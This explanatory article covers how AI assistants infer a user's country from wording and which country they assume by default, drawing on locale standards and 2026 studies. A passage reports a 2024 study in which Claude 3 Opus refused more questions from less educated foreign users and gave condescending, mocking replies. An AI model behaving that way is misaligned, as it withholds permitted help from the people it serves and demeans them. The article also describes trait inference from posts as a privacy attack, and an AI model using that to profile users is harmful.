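# How AI assistants infer a user's country and context from language, and when they should ask

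## Why does the right answer depend on where the user is?

People in most countries use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many of their questions have different correct answers in different countries. If an individual taxpayer asks "When does the tax year end?", the answer is 31 December in the United States, 5 April in the United Kingdom, 30 June in Australia and the last day of February in South Africa. The same English wording suits all four countries, so an assistant must either pick one or reply in a way that does not depend on the country. Models often answer for the wrong country.

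### Language, locale and jurisdiction

English, Hindi and Korean are languages. A locale is a language together with a region and its conventions, such as French as used in Switzerland. Programmers use the word "locale" a little more narrowly. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, treats a locale as an identifier for a set of preferences. W3C's draft glossary, *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), says these preferences include how to present numbers and dates, how to sort lists, and whether to use a 12-hour or 24-hour clock.

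A jurisdiction is the country or region whose laws and public rules apply to a question. It may differ from both the locale and the user's physical location. Someone who lives in Annecy and works in Geneva writes French as the French do, but Swiss law sets their minimum holiday. An American in London may have two tax years to consider, because the United States taxes its citizens abroad. For an emergency number, only the phone's location matters. "Where the user is" is therefore a shorthand that is literally accurate only for some questions.

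A locale-ambiguous question is one whose correct answer depends on a country or region that it does not name. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents LocQA, a Google Research test set of 44 such questions in 12 languages, with answers for 49 locales. A locale is a pairing of language and region, so Switzerland appears under both French and German, and the United States under both English and Spanish. A question is not locale-ambiguous if it contains a detail specific to one country. For example, "When does HMRC's tax year end?" has a single answer because HMRC is the British tax authority.

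The questions in LocQA give an idea of the range. They include whether a driver may turn right on a red light, what plug a household uses, when people retire, whether pepper spray is illegal and which days make up the weekend. Even among four rich, mostly English-speaking countries the answers to everyday questions scatter:

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
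| End of the individual tax year | 31 December | 31 December | 5 April | 30 June |
| Emergency number | 911 | 911 | 999 or 112 | 000 |
| Minimum age to buy alcohol | 21 | 18 or 19, by province | 18 | 18 |
| Usual reading of 03/04/2026 | 4 March | 4 March or 3 April | 3 April | 3 April |
| Usual meaning of "dollars" | US dollars | Canadian dollars | US dollars | Australian dollars |
| Common name of the same painkiller | acetaminophen | acetaminophen | paracetamol | paracetamol |

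Unlike the other examples, dates and dollar amounts can be ambiguous in the user's own message. If a user mentions a salary of 60,000 dollars, or a visa that runs out on 03/04/2026, the assistant must work out which currency or date is meant before using it. With medicine names, the user may misunderstand the assistant's answer. A parent in Sydney who reads a dose for acetaminophen may not realise that the paracetamol in the cupboard is the same drug, and could give both. The Canadian entry for alcohol shows that knowing the country is sometimes not enough, because the answer depends on the province.

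### Why people leave the country out

Neighbours don't usually name their country when they talk to each other, because it would sound odd. Mor-Lan and colleagues connect this habit with the philosopher Paul Grice, noting that speakers normally omit whatever seems obvious to them and that this creates ambiguity. Grice held that conversation rests on cooperation. One of the maxims he derived from this is the maxim of quantity, under which a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. An office worker in Leeds who asks a colleague when the tax year ends follows this maxim. Adding "in the United Kingdom" would give more information than the colleague needs, and the colleague might wonder whether some other country had come up.

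The colleague fills the gap from shared surroundings. Unless the product passes along some location data, an assistant may have little more than the words of the conversation. But the country is as obvious to the user as it was in the office, so they don't think to mention it. This makes the omission hard to fix by telling people to write better questions.

Grice's maxim of quantity also says to give no more information than is needed, and this applies to replies as well. If a person in Leeds asks when the tax year ends, an assistant that lists the dates for forty countries would answer the question but also include thirty-nine countries the person didn't need.

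### How ordinary software separates language from region

Engineers faced this problem in web software long before it came up in chatbots, and they addressed it with language tags, which record language and region separately. A language tag is a short string made of parts called subtags, separated by hyphens. In "fr-CA", "fr" stands for French and "CA" for Canada. "en-GB" is British English, and "es-419" is Latin American Spanish, with 419 as the code for Latin America. The region is optional, so a program may receive only "en" and still need to decide whether to show miles or kilometres.

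The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, publishes a table of "likely subtags" for filling in a missing script or region. Under the Unicode (2026) standard for locale data, a program first looks for an entry that matches the language, script and region it has. If there is none, it tries language and script, then language and region, then the language alone, stopping at the first match. It then copies only the missing parts from that entry. For example, "zh" (Chinese) becomes "zh-Hans-CN", meaning Chinese in simplified characters in mainland China, while "zh-TW" becomes "zh-Hant-TW", meaning Chinese in traditional characters in Taiwan.

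English without a region becomes "en-US". The standard calls for this step before a program looks up regional settings such as the measurement system or the details of the week, so software given only "English" will apply American conventions. Unicode's *Default Content*, a companion list on which the likely-subtags table is partly based, gives Brazil as the default for Portuguese. The default region in that list is typically the one with the most speakers, but Spanish defaults to Spain even though Mexico has more than twice as many people. A test of JavaScript software by Bargull (2018) reflects this default by expecting the tag "es-ES-preeuro" to shorten to "es-preeuro", which loses no information only if the table would restore Spain.

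Unicode describes the table as "heuristically derived" and liable to change, and it does need corrections. One ticket in the project's bug tracker is titled *Likely region for Malay should be Malaysia, not Togo*. Because the table is a file, anyone can find and report such an error. A language model has no such file. Its default country, the one whose facts it gives when a question names none, results from training, and researchers can discover it only by asking the model questions and looking at the answers.

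The notation can also specify a region that differs from the one associated with the language. The tag "en-US-u-rg-gbzzzz" describes a person who reads American English but wants British regional settings, and software that follows the standard will use British regional data for that person. Unicode's locale data is meant for tasks like formatting dates, naming currencies and sorting lists, and doesn't cover tax law. A correct tag therefore lets a program write 5 April in the right format, but doesn't indicate that the UK tax year ends that day.

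Most people never set such a tag deliberately. Their browser sends one in the Accept-Language header that accompanies requests for web pages, and developers have long used it to guess where a visitor is. W3C's *Is it a good idea to use the HTTP Accept-Language header* advises developers against relying on the header alone to determine a locale. The header may be an adequate starting point on a first visit, provided that the user can correct the guess and the site remembers the correction.

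That advice gives the example of a shop that must choose a currency for a visitor whose browser sends only "de", for German. Germany has 83 million people, Austria 8 million, and Switzerland 8 million, of whom about 65% speak German. A shop that assumes the euro will be wrong for 5.4% of its German-speaking customers, or just over 5 million people. W3C says developers can make that assumption if they accept the risk, but adds that it is "a lot simpler to ask the user". The calculation is harder for Spanish and English. Even a tag that includes a region doesn't establish where the user is, because a visitor with "es-MX" may prefer Mexican Spanish and live in the United States.

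The risk of guessing a user's country depends on the question as much as on the language. Germany and Austria use the euro and Switzerland uses the franc, but all three tax individuals by the calendar year. If someone asks in German when the tax year ends, answering 31 December is wrong only if they pay tax somewhere else. In English, the same answer is right for the United States, Canada and Ireland but wrong for the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India.

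### Four ways to reply

Suppose the person in Leeds asks an assistant the tax question. The shortest reply is "The tax year ends on 31 December." This is a silent guess, an answer for one country that does not say which country the assistant assumed. The date is correct for the United States, and the reply gives no reason to doubt it. Someone who has filed British tax returns for years will probably notice the mistake, but someone who arrived in Britain last autumn is more likely to ask the question and may not notice.

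An assistant can state its assumption about the user's country, as in "In the United States, the tax year ends on 31 December." The answer still covers only one country, but the four extra words make an otherwise undetectable error obvious, so the user can correct it. This is close to W3C's recommendation that websites make a first guess that the user can override. It relies on the user reading the qualification and bothering to write back.

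A multi-country answer lists several countries side by side: 31 December in the United States, 5 April in the United Kingdom, 30 June in Australia. The person in Leeds finds the right date without sending another message. This works well when there are few plausible countries and the answer for each is short. It works badly for a question like "How do I appeal a tax bill?", where each country needs a page. It also doesn't help anyone whose country is not listed, and a full list can be long, since LocQA has 20 locales for Spanish alone.

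The assistant can also ask a clarifying question, which is a request to the user for missing information, made before or while answering. Here it could ask, "Which country do you pay tax in?" The right answer depends on that country, so the question also works for the American in London, whom "Where are you?" would mislead. The drawback is that the user has to go through another exchange. The assistant can also combine an answer with a question, for example by giving the American date and asking the user to name their country if it is a different one.

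An assistant can also avoid choosing a country by saying that the date depends on national tax law. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) labelled such replies "generic". They gave seven models 60 short prompts about taxes, labour protections, public services and similar matters, without naming a country. A generic reply may be fine for a prompt about the principles of taxation, but it is useless to someone who wants a date, even though it is accurate.

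Their labels do not exactly match the four kinds of reply. A response counts as American if it names the United States or only refers to an American institution such as the Internal Revenue Service. A stated assumption and a silent guess can therefore receive the same label, although they leave the user in very different positions.

An unstated guess about the user's country can also be wrong without producing a wrong answer. Wang and Suresh cite a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. The tax-year question would not have exposed that mistake, because the year ends on 31 December in both countries. A follow-up question about the filing deadline might have, because most Canadians must file by 30 April and most Americans by 15 April.

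### Knowing a fact and choosing it

An assistant that gives the person in Leeds an American date may not have learned the British date, or it may have learned it and still selected the American one. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the first a matter of capability and the second a matter of propensity. They argue that most earlier tests of cultural and regional knowledge measured only capability, because the questions named the country. For example, "When does the tax year end in the United Kingdom?" leaves the model no country to choose. Researchers can separate the two by asking the same question with and without the country. If a model answers 5 April when the question names the United Kingdom and 31 December when it names no country, it has learned the British date but selected the American one, so more training data about British tax would do little to help.

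This test is also harder to interpret when countries share an answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues illustrate their distinction with a model that can state Indonesia's drinking age but defaults to American norms when a user asks in Indonesian. Their data list the age as 21 in both countries, so the reply wouldn't show which country's rule the model had applied. They call this a collision and have to correct for it in their measures.

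Several stages in making an assistant can affect which country it chooses. A base model is a network trained to predict text, so it continues the tax question with whatever is likely to come next, which may be a date or another question. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests. The model can choose among the four replies only after this training, because a base model has no user to ask. A system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation to direct the model's behaviour, can supply the missing country. It can also limit the possible replies without mentioning countries. One system prompt in Wang and Suresh's experiment contained the instruction "Give only one answer", which all but forbids listing several countries and discourages asking.

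## What do the language and wording of a question reveal about the person asking?

If neither the user nor the system prompt names a country, the assistant has to infer it from the conversation. The language of a question is evidence of where the person is, but much stronger evidence for Japanese, which points to one country, than for English, which points to dozens. Users of AI assistants also span more countries than languages. Anthropic, which makes Claude, interviewed users in 159 countries and 70 languages for *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

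### How strong the evidence from language is

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a conversation comes from a particular country once its language is known:

P(country | language) = P(language | country) × P(country) ÷ P(language)

P(country) is the share of all the assistant's conversations that come from the country. P(language | country) is the share of that country's conversations that are in the language, and P(language) is the share of all the assistant's conversations that are in the language.

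Population is a poor substitute for P(country). India has about four times as many people as the United States but accounts for a third as much use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, put the American share at 21.6% in August 2025. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) gives the Index's figures for India (7.2%) and for Brazil, Japan and South Korea (3.7% each). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has newer data, but its country map ranks countries by messages per person and doesn't give each country's share of use.

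For P(language), OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English make up over half of active ChatGPT users. The calculation here assumes that English accounts for 50% of conversations, which takes an upper limit for ChatGPT's users and applies it to Claude's conversations. It also assumes that 90% of American conversations are in English. Then:

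P(United States | English) = 0.90 × 0.216 ÷ 0.50 = 0.39

The United States is the best single guess for the user's country in an English conversation, but it is wrong about three times in five. The guess would be right 32% of the time if English made up 60% of conversations, and 49% of the time if English made up 40%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| | Share of Claude.ai use | Share of those conversations in English | Chance that a conversation in English comes from there |
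|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6% | 90% (assumed) | 39% |
| India | 7.2% | 80% (assumed) | 12% |
| United Kingdom | 3.5% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) | 6% |
| Everywhere else | 67.7% (the remainder) | 32% (follows from the assumed 50% overall) | 43% |

Japanese gives a very different result. Assume that 90% of conversations from Japan are in Japanese, and that 0.1% of conversations from everywhere else are:

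P(Japan | Japanese) = (0.90 × 0.037) ÷ (0.90 × 0.037 + 0.001 × 0.963) = 0.97

The 0.1% figure is the weak point in this estimate. If Japanese speakers abroad accounted for 0.5% of conversations outside Japan, the chance that a user writing in Japanese is in Japan would fall to 87%. Even then, an assistant that assumes such a user is in Japan will usually be right.

The starting shares go out of date. Anthropic reported that India's share of Claude.ai use was 5.8% by November 2025, which would lower India's chance in the table from 12% to 9%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that in the second quarter of 2026 ChatGPT use per person rose fastest in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa.

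The topic of a question also gives clues about where the person lives. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use is more common in richer countries and coursework in poorer ones, so people asking about their own taxes probably live in richer countries than Claude's users as a whole. A question about tax in English is also more likely to come from an American in the week of the US filing deadline than in October. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the deadline, as on an average day in May.

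### What a second clue adds

"When does the tax year end?" contains no word that British and American writers spell differently, but longer messages usually contain more clues. The strength of a clue depends on how much more often it appears in messages from one country than in messages from others. Suppose that people in the United Kingdom mention HMRC 200 times as often as people elsewhere. Before any clues, the odds that a conversation in English is British are about 6 to 94. If the message mentions HMRC, multiplying the 6 by 200 gives odds of 1,200 to 94, or a probability of about 93%.

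The table applies the same method to several clues. Every figure in its second column is an assumption.

| Clue in an English message | How common the clue is | United States | India | United Kingdom | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 39% | 12% | 6% | 43% |
| "color" | Chosen over "colour" by 98% of writers in the US, 20% in India, 5% in the UK, 30% elsewhere | 71% | 4% | 1% | 24% |
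| "colour" | The other 2%, 80%, 95% and 70% | 2% | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| "HMRC" | 200 times as common from the UK | 3% | 1% | 93% | 3% |
| "401(k)", an American workplace pension | 200 times as common from the US | 99% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |

The spelling "colour" almost rules out an American writer, but the chance that the writer is British is still only 13%, because Indians, Australians, Nigerians and many others spell the word that way too. An assistant that sees this spelling has good reason to stop assuming the user is American, but if it switched to British law, it would usually pick the wrong country.

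Some currency names narrow down the country more than others. A salary in rupees suggests India but also fits Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka, and "dollars" rules out very little. How much a city's name reveals depends on the rest of the sentence. "I've just moved to Leeds" gives the country where the person lives, while "I'm flying to Leeds on Friday" suggests that they live somewhere else. The person's network address may also be a clue, if the product passes it to the model.

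Multiplying the effects of several clues together is correct only if the clues are independent within each country. "Colour" and "organise" in the same message are close to one clue, since both come from the same schooling or the same spell-checker. A phone set to American English can also change a British writer's "colour" to "color" before the assistant sees it.

### Where the person comes from, lives and needs an answer for

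The calculation above estimates where a conversation comes from, but to answer a question correctly, an assistant needs to know which jurisdiction's rules apply. The language may reflect a third place, the country where the person grew up. A student from Seoul living in Melbourne asks in Korean how many hours a week her visa allows her to work. Her language suggests South Korea, but she needs Australian rules. A man in Lagos who asks in English about an American visa interview needs American rules. A woman born in Mexico and living in Chicago asks in Spanish how to inherit her mother's house in Puebla. She needs mainly Mexican law, so her country of origin is a better guide than her country of residence.

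Language is weakest as evidence of a person's country for the questions that newcomers need to ask. The 97% for Japanese is an average over all topics, and it is too high for questions that people who have moved abroad ask far more often than people at home. Someone who grew up in Japan, for example, rarely needs to ask which number to call for an ambulance there. If Japanese speakers abroad are ten times as likely as those in Japan to ask an assistant for the local emergency number, the chance that such a question in Japanese comes from Japan falls to 78%.

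Some people write in English by choice, so their language may not show which country they are in. A programmer in Warsaw may use English with an assistant because her software's documentation is in English, then keep using it when she asks about sick pay. If she learned American spelling at school, her spelling may also wrongly suggest that she is in the United States. Her message may not suggest Poland unless she mentions a Polish institution, a Polish town or a sum in złoty.

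### How well models infer traits from text

Language models are good at picking up such clues when they have enough text. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich began a line of research on attribute inference, or working out personal traits that a writer has not stated. According to *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), their work showed that a model can recover location, income and education from a person's posts in a single pass. *GraphProfiler* treats this as a privacy attack and measures how often it succeeds.

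Khan and colleagues compared three methods on SynthPAI, a set of invented comment histories in which each author's traits are known. The test covered 269 users and eight traits, including current location and place of birth. Every method used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The method from Staab's group, which gives the model the whole history and asks for a profile, was right 88.7% of the time. GraphProfiler, which first turns the posts into a network of linked facts so it can show which posts led to each conclusion, scored 86.7%. For location, a correct country counted as right even if the model missed the city, and the country is the level of detail a tax question needs.

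Khan and colleagues address the confusions described above in their instructions to the model. For location, the model should infer only current residence, and separate it from travel, childhood, family origin and countries the user merely discusses. It should give weight to routines described in the present tense, such as a commute or rent, and to "here" and "my city". It should not "default to any country from generic urban living, English text" or professional context. Separate instructions for place of birth direct the model to phrases such as "grew up" and "back home". An assistant could follow much the same rules when it chooses a country.

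Khan and colleagues also instruct the model to always name a place and never answer "unknown", which would suit an assistant badly. A success rate measured this way doesn't show whether the model can tell a well-supported guess from a poor one, although the instructions do ask for a confidence score from 1 to 5. The histories are also artificial, and a second test on real Reddit comments covered only age and sex.

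An assistant usually has much less text than GraphProfiler, which had each user's whole comment history. GraphProfiler tended to base its conclusions on a few revealing posts. When Khan and colleagues deleted the posts it had cited in cases it got right, its success rate fell from 100% to 66.4%, and location was among the traits most affected. Deleting the same number of posts at random lowered the rate to 80.9%. A single question about the tax year may contain no such clue. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more to go on. If a user mentioned a landlord in Leeds in March, it can infer the country when the user asks about tax in May.

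### Education and fluency

Wording also carries information about a person's schooling and command of the language. Anthropic uses a Claude model with fixed instructions to estimate the years of education needed to understand a user's message and Claude's reply. Averaged by country, the estimates for messages and replies were very strongly correlated, at above 0.92. In the June report, replies required about one more year of education than messages on average. Anthropic cautions that some of this gap may come from people typing tersely and informally. For the same reason, a message may be a poor guide to its writer's education, as when a professor asks for a recipe in the same words anyone else would use.

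The correlation doesn't establish that Claude adapts to the individual, because asking for help with a thesis produces difficult text in both the request and the reply, whoever asks. If a model does adapt, a plainer explanation may help someone with little English. But the facts should stay the same, and with some older models they did not.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers did not depend on who was asking. The set included 1,000 school-level science questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and the researchers compared the results with those for the same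 questions without a biography.

All three models tested did worse on TruthfulQA when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker. Claude 3 Opus had the largest drops. It answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 barely changed, scoring 96.2%, 96.2% and 95.4% in the same three cases. Country of origin alone had little effect on GPT-4 or on Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta. Claude did somewhat worse for highly educated users from Iran, but not for those from China.

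Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they marked 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users as condescending, patronising or mocking, including some in imitation broken English. In other cases, the model refused because of the background the user had shared, but answered the same question correctly for other users.

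All three models date from early 2024, several generations ago, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants behave this way. The experiment also stated the traits outright. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies when asked for someone "very uneducated", in some cases with "speaks poor English" added, and the results may be cruder than anything a real user would write. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave to future work whether a model reacts the same way to a few grammatical mistakes. Their results do show that information about a user can make answers worse even when it is irrelevant to the question.

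### The case against guessing, and a reply

One objection to inferring a user's country is privacy. People who ask about tax have not agreed to let a company work out where they live, and they may have left the country out on purpose. The harm grows as inferences accumulate. Khan and colleagues' main example is a user who in one comment mentions counting every yuan and in two others mentions combining work with study. Together the remarks identify a low-income student, and the currency suggests China. An assistant with a memory can build such a profile over months without the user seeing it.

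The other objection is that guessing from how someone writes stereotypes them. It treats them as a typical member of a group and may bring in associations unrelated to the question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models make racist decisions about people based on their dialect, and Kantharuban and colleagues (2025), who found that a user's identity biases the recommendations chatbots give. A Hindi speaker born in Chicago has a milder version of the same complaint if an assistant answers every legal question they ask in Hindi with Indian law.

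An assistant cannot avoid inference altogether. Answering a Korean question in Korean assumes that the person reads Korean. An assistant that ignores every clue and gives 31 December as the end of the tax year has still assumed a country, using less evidence than it had. If a user in Leeds mentions HMRC, the UK tax authority, ignoring that clue and answering for the United States does not give them any more privacy.

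This reply holds for the country a question concerns, but not for everything a model could infer. The date of the tax year doesn't depend on the user's birthplace, ethnicity or schooling, so an assistant doesn't need to estimate them to answer. It rarely needs the city either. Inferring the country from "HMRC", which the user wrote to get a relevant answer, also differs from drawing conclusions from their grammar mistakes, which they would probably have preferred to hide.

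How the assistant words its assumption also matters. If it writes "In India, the tax year ends on 31 March", a reader in Chicago can see that this doesn't apply to them. If it writes "Since you live in India, your tax year ends on 31 March", it is making a claim about the reader that may be false, and that they may find intrusive even if it is true.

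## Which country do models assume when none is named?

If a question names no country and its wording gives no clue, the country in a model's answer comes from its training. Two studies from 2026 found that in English this is usually the United States. In other languages it is usually a country where people speak the language, but the American answer often appears beside the local one and sometimes replaces it. The studies differ on how common American answers are in these languages, largely because they use different methods to count replies that mention several countries.

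### Sixty prompts in English and Chinese

To write prompts with no hint of a country, Wang and Suresh listed topics that people raise with governments, then removed country names, statutes, agencies and local terms. This left short noun phrases such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher wrote each of the 60 prompts in English and Chinese.

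Four of the seven models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions: no system prompt, a "helpful assistant" system prompt with instructions to answer directly and concisely, and a system prompt that required a single answer. This produced 2,520 replies.

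One annotator, fluent in both languages, read all the replies in random order without knowing which model wrote them, and recorded which country's rules each reply mainly used. Replies that named several countries without settling on one had their own label, as did generic replies. The table shows the results with no system prompt and with the demand for a single answer.

| System prompt | Models from | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another country's | Several countries | Generic |
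|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| None | China | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| None | China | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| One answer only | US | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 39.6% |
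| One answer only | China | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| One answer only | China | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

With no system prompt, most English replies avoided choosing a country. Across the seven models, 46% compared several countries, 25% gave general answers, and 24% used American rules. In Chinese, 51% of replies used China's rules and 1% used American ones. Asking for a concise answer barely changed how often models chose one country in English. It mainly replaced comparisons with general answers, which are shorter.

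Telling the model to give a single answer had a much larger effect. In English, 74.5% of replies then used US rules, about three times the share without a system prompt. In Chinese, 53.3% used China's. A developer who adds such an instruction to keep replies short may therefore cause an assistant to guess the user's country when it otherwise would not.

A model can follow the instruction without picking a country, because a general description is also a single answer. In Chinese, 43% of replies were general descriptions. Among the Chinese developers' models, these became so much more common that the share of replies using China's rules fell from 61.7% to 46.1%.

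The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's nationality. Under every system prompt, all seven models applied China's rules more often when prompted in Chinese and American rules more often when prompted in English. When the Chinese developers' models settled on one country in response to English prompts, they chose the United States 63% of the time with no system prompt and 90% of the time when they could give only one answer.

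Individual models still varied widely. Across the three conditions combined, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English replies and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

### What the audit can and cannot support

People seldom type "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" into a chatbot. The phrase reads like an encyclopedia title, so a general overview is a reasonable response. Someone who types "What's the minimum wage?" wants a number, which a model can give only by choosing at least one country. The large share of generic and comparative replies may therefore overstate how careful models are with ordinary questions. Wang and Suresh describe the prompts as diagnostic probes and do not present them as a sample of what people ask.

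Some prompts also contain small clues to a country. Two of the English ones use the American spelling "labor". The Chinese ones use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The prompt on administrative appeals also uses the mainland legal term, *xingzheng fuyi*, rather than Taiwan's *suyuan*. These details may explain part of the apparent effect of language. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that wording differs between the two versions, and that companies may add hidden instructions to models accessed over the internet. They claim an association between language and country, not causation.

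The labels rest mainly on one person's judgement. A second annotator independently labelled 150 of the replies and agreed with the first on 83%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. That is enough agreement to support differences as large as 1% versus 51%. Covering only two languages is a more serious limitation, because Chinese is unusual in that one country has most of its speakers and produces most of its text.

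Answers based on China's rules suit most people who write to DeepSeek in Chinese. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their assistants in mainland China, so a larger share of their Chinese-language users live in places such as Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States. China is therefore a worse default for an American company's model than for a Chinese company's.

### How LocQA measures bias

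LocQA covers more languages and consists of questions about specific facts, such as the national currency or the emergency number. Mor-Lan and colleagues hired 16 bilingual annotators to translate the questions and find the correct answers for each locale. For each language, they aimed to include every country with at least a million native speakers. A second annotator checked each translation and answer. The 44 questions and 49 locales give 2,156 answers, some of which are "not applicable", for instance where a country has never had a president.

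The translators had to keep the questions ambiguous. The Hebrew version uses a general word for parliament, because "Knesset" would have identified the country. Each model received only the question. The 32 models include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, and the newest came out in late 2025. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the countries whose answers each reply gave as correct. People checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

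Global bias measures how much more often the US answer appears in non-English replies than the data would predict. For one language:

Global bias = P(observed) − P(expected)

P(observed) is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the US answer. P(expected) is the share of questions for which the correct local answer matches the US answer. Subtracting P(expected) from P(observed) corrects for these matches, such as the drinking age of 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues average the result over the 11 languages other than English.

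Regional bias measures how far a model over- or under-represents one country among those sharing a language. For a country c:

Regional bias(c) = P(observed, c) ÷ P(expected, c)

P(observed, c) is the country's share of all matches between the model's replies and the countries' correct answers. P(expected, c) is its share of a similar count made from the data, in which answers that several countries share carry more weight. A value above 1 means the model over-represents the country, and a value below 1 means it under-represents the country.

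Here is a small invented example with four questions in Portuguese, for which LocQA has two locales.

| Question | United States | Brazil | Portugal | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the days of the weekend? | Saturday, Sunday | Saturday, Sunday | Saturday, Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| What is the national currency? | Dollar | Real | Euro | The real |
| What is the legal drinking age? | 21 | 18 | 18 | 18 in Brazil, 21 in the United States |
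| What is my telephone country code? | +1 | +55 | +351 | +55 |

The US answer appears in two of the four replies, so P(observed) is 0.50. Only the weekend question has a US answer that is also correct in Brazil and Portugal, so P(expected) is 0.25. If the answer had been correct in just one of the two countries, that question would have counted for half. Global bias is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Regional bias is a country's observed share of matches divided by its expected share. The replies match Brazil's answer four times and Portugal's twice, so Brazil's observed share is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, and Portugal's is 0.33. The two countries have the same answer to two questions and different answers to the other two, so each has an expected share of 0.50. This gives a regional bias of 1.33 for Brazil and 0.67 for Portugal. Mor-Lan and colleagues score a whole model by the average distance of these values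 from 1, which here is 0.33.

### Which countries gain and lose

On average across the models, 50% of non-English replies gave the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, a global bias of 0.24. Falcon 3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, scored about 0, and Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42. Mor-Lan and colleagues identified four kinds of replies in which the US answer was more than a coincidence.

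| Kind | What the reply does | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the telephone country code, a model lists Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
| Selection | Prefers an answer that the US shares with some of the language's countries but not others | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model says 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain |
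| Erasure | Gives the American answer in place of the local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model says 17 September 1787 |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by contrast with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, a model compares them with English |

Global bias also depended on the subject. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, such as those on currencies, plugs and anthems, but only 0.05 for questions about law, such as whether pepper spray is illegal. The legal figure comes from only a handful of questions, so it is weak evidence that models handle law better.

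Another group of questions is about language, such as the longest word in the dictionary or the first letter of the alphabet. The "US answer" to these questions is the answer for English, so the group's global bias of 0.23 is weak evidence of which country's rules a model would apply.

Different models tended to over-represent the same countries among those that share a language. In Spanish, they over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

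Population explains part of this pattern. When Mor-Lan and colleagues plotted regional bias against the number of people in each country who speak the language, a logarithmic curve accounted for 41% of the variation (R² = 0.41), compared with 14% for a straight line. On the logarithmic curve, a country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, but its predicted score is only 0.25 higher.

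The fit leaves 59% of the variation unexplained, so Mor-Lan and colleagues go too far in calling the models "demographic probability engines". The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers, but models still assume France instead. France has far more text online and far more influence in publishing and news, which speaker counts don't capture.

### What instruction tuning changes

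Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open models with the base models they were developed from to see where the bias arises. They first showed both versions three solved examples so that the base models would answer the question instead of just continuing the text. The examples, such as 2 + 2 and the planet closest to the Sun, had answers that are the same everywhere.

In every model family, the instruction-tuned version had a higher global bias than its base version, while regional bias usually fell after tuning. Mor-Lan and colleagues call this rise in global bias a "Cultural Alignment Tax", a drawback of making models follow instructions. Larger models also had a higher global bias than smaller ones.

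Their explanation is that tuning teaches models to offer more options. They counted how many different answers in each reply were correct in at least one country, and this number rose after tuning in every case. The size of the increase correlated strongly with the rise in global bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was only 0.47, which could be due to chance with so few models.

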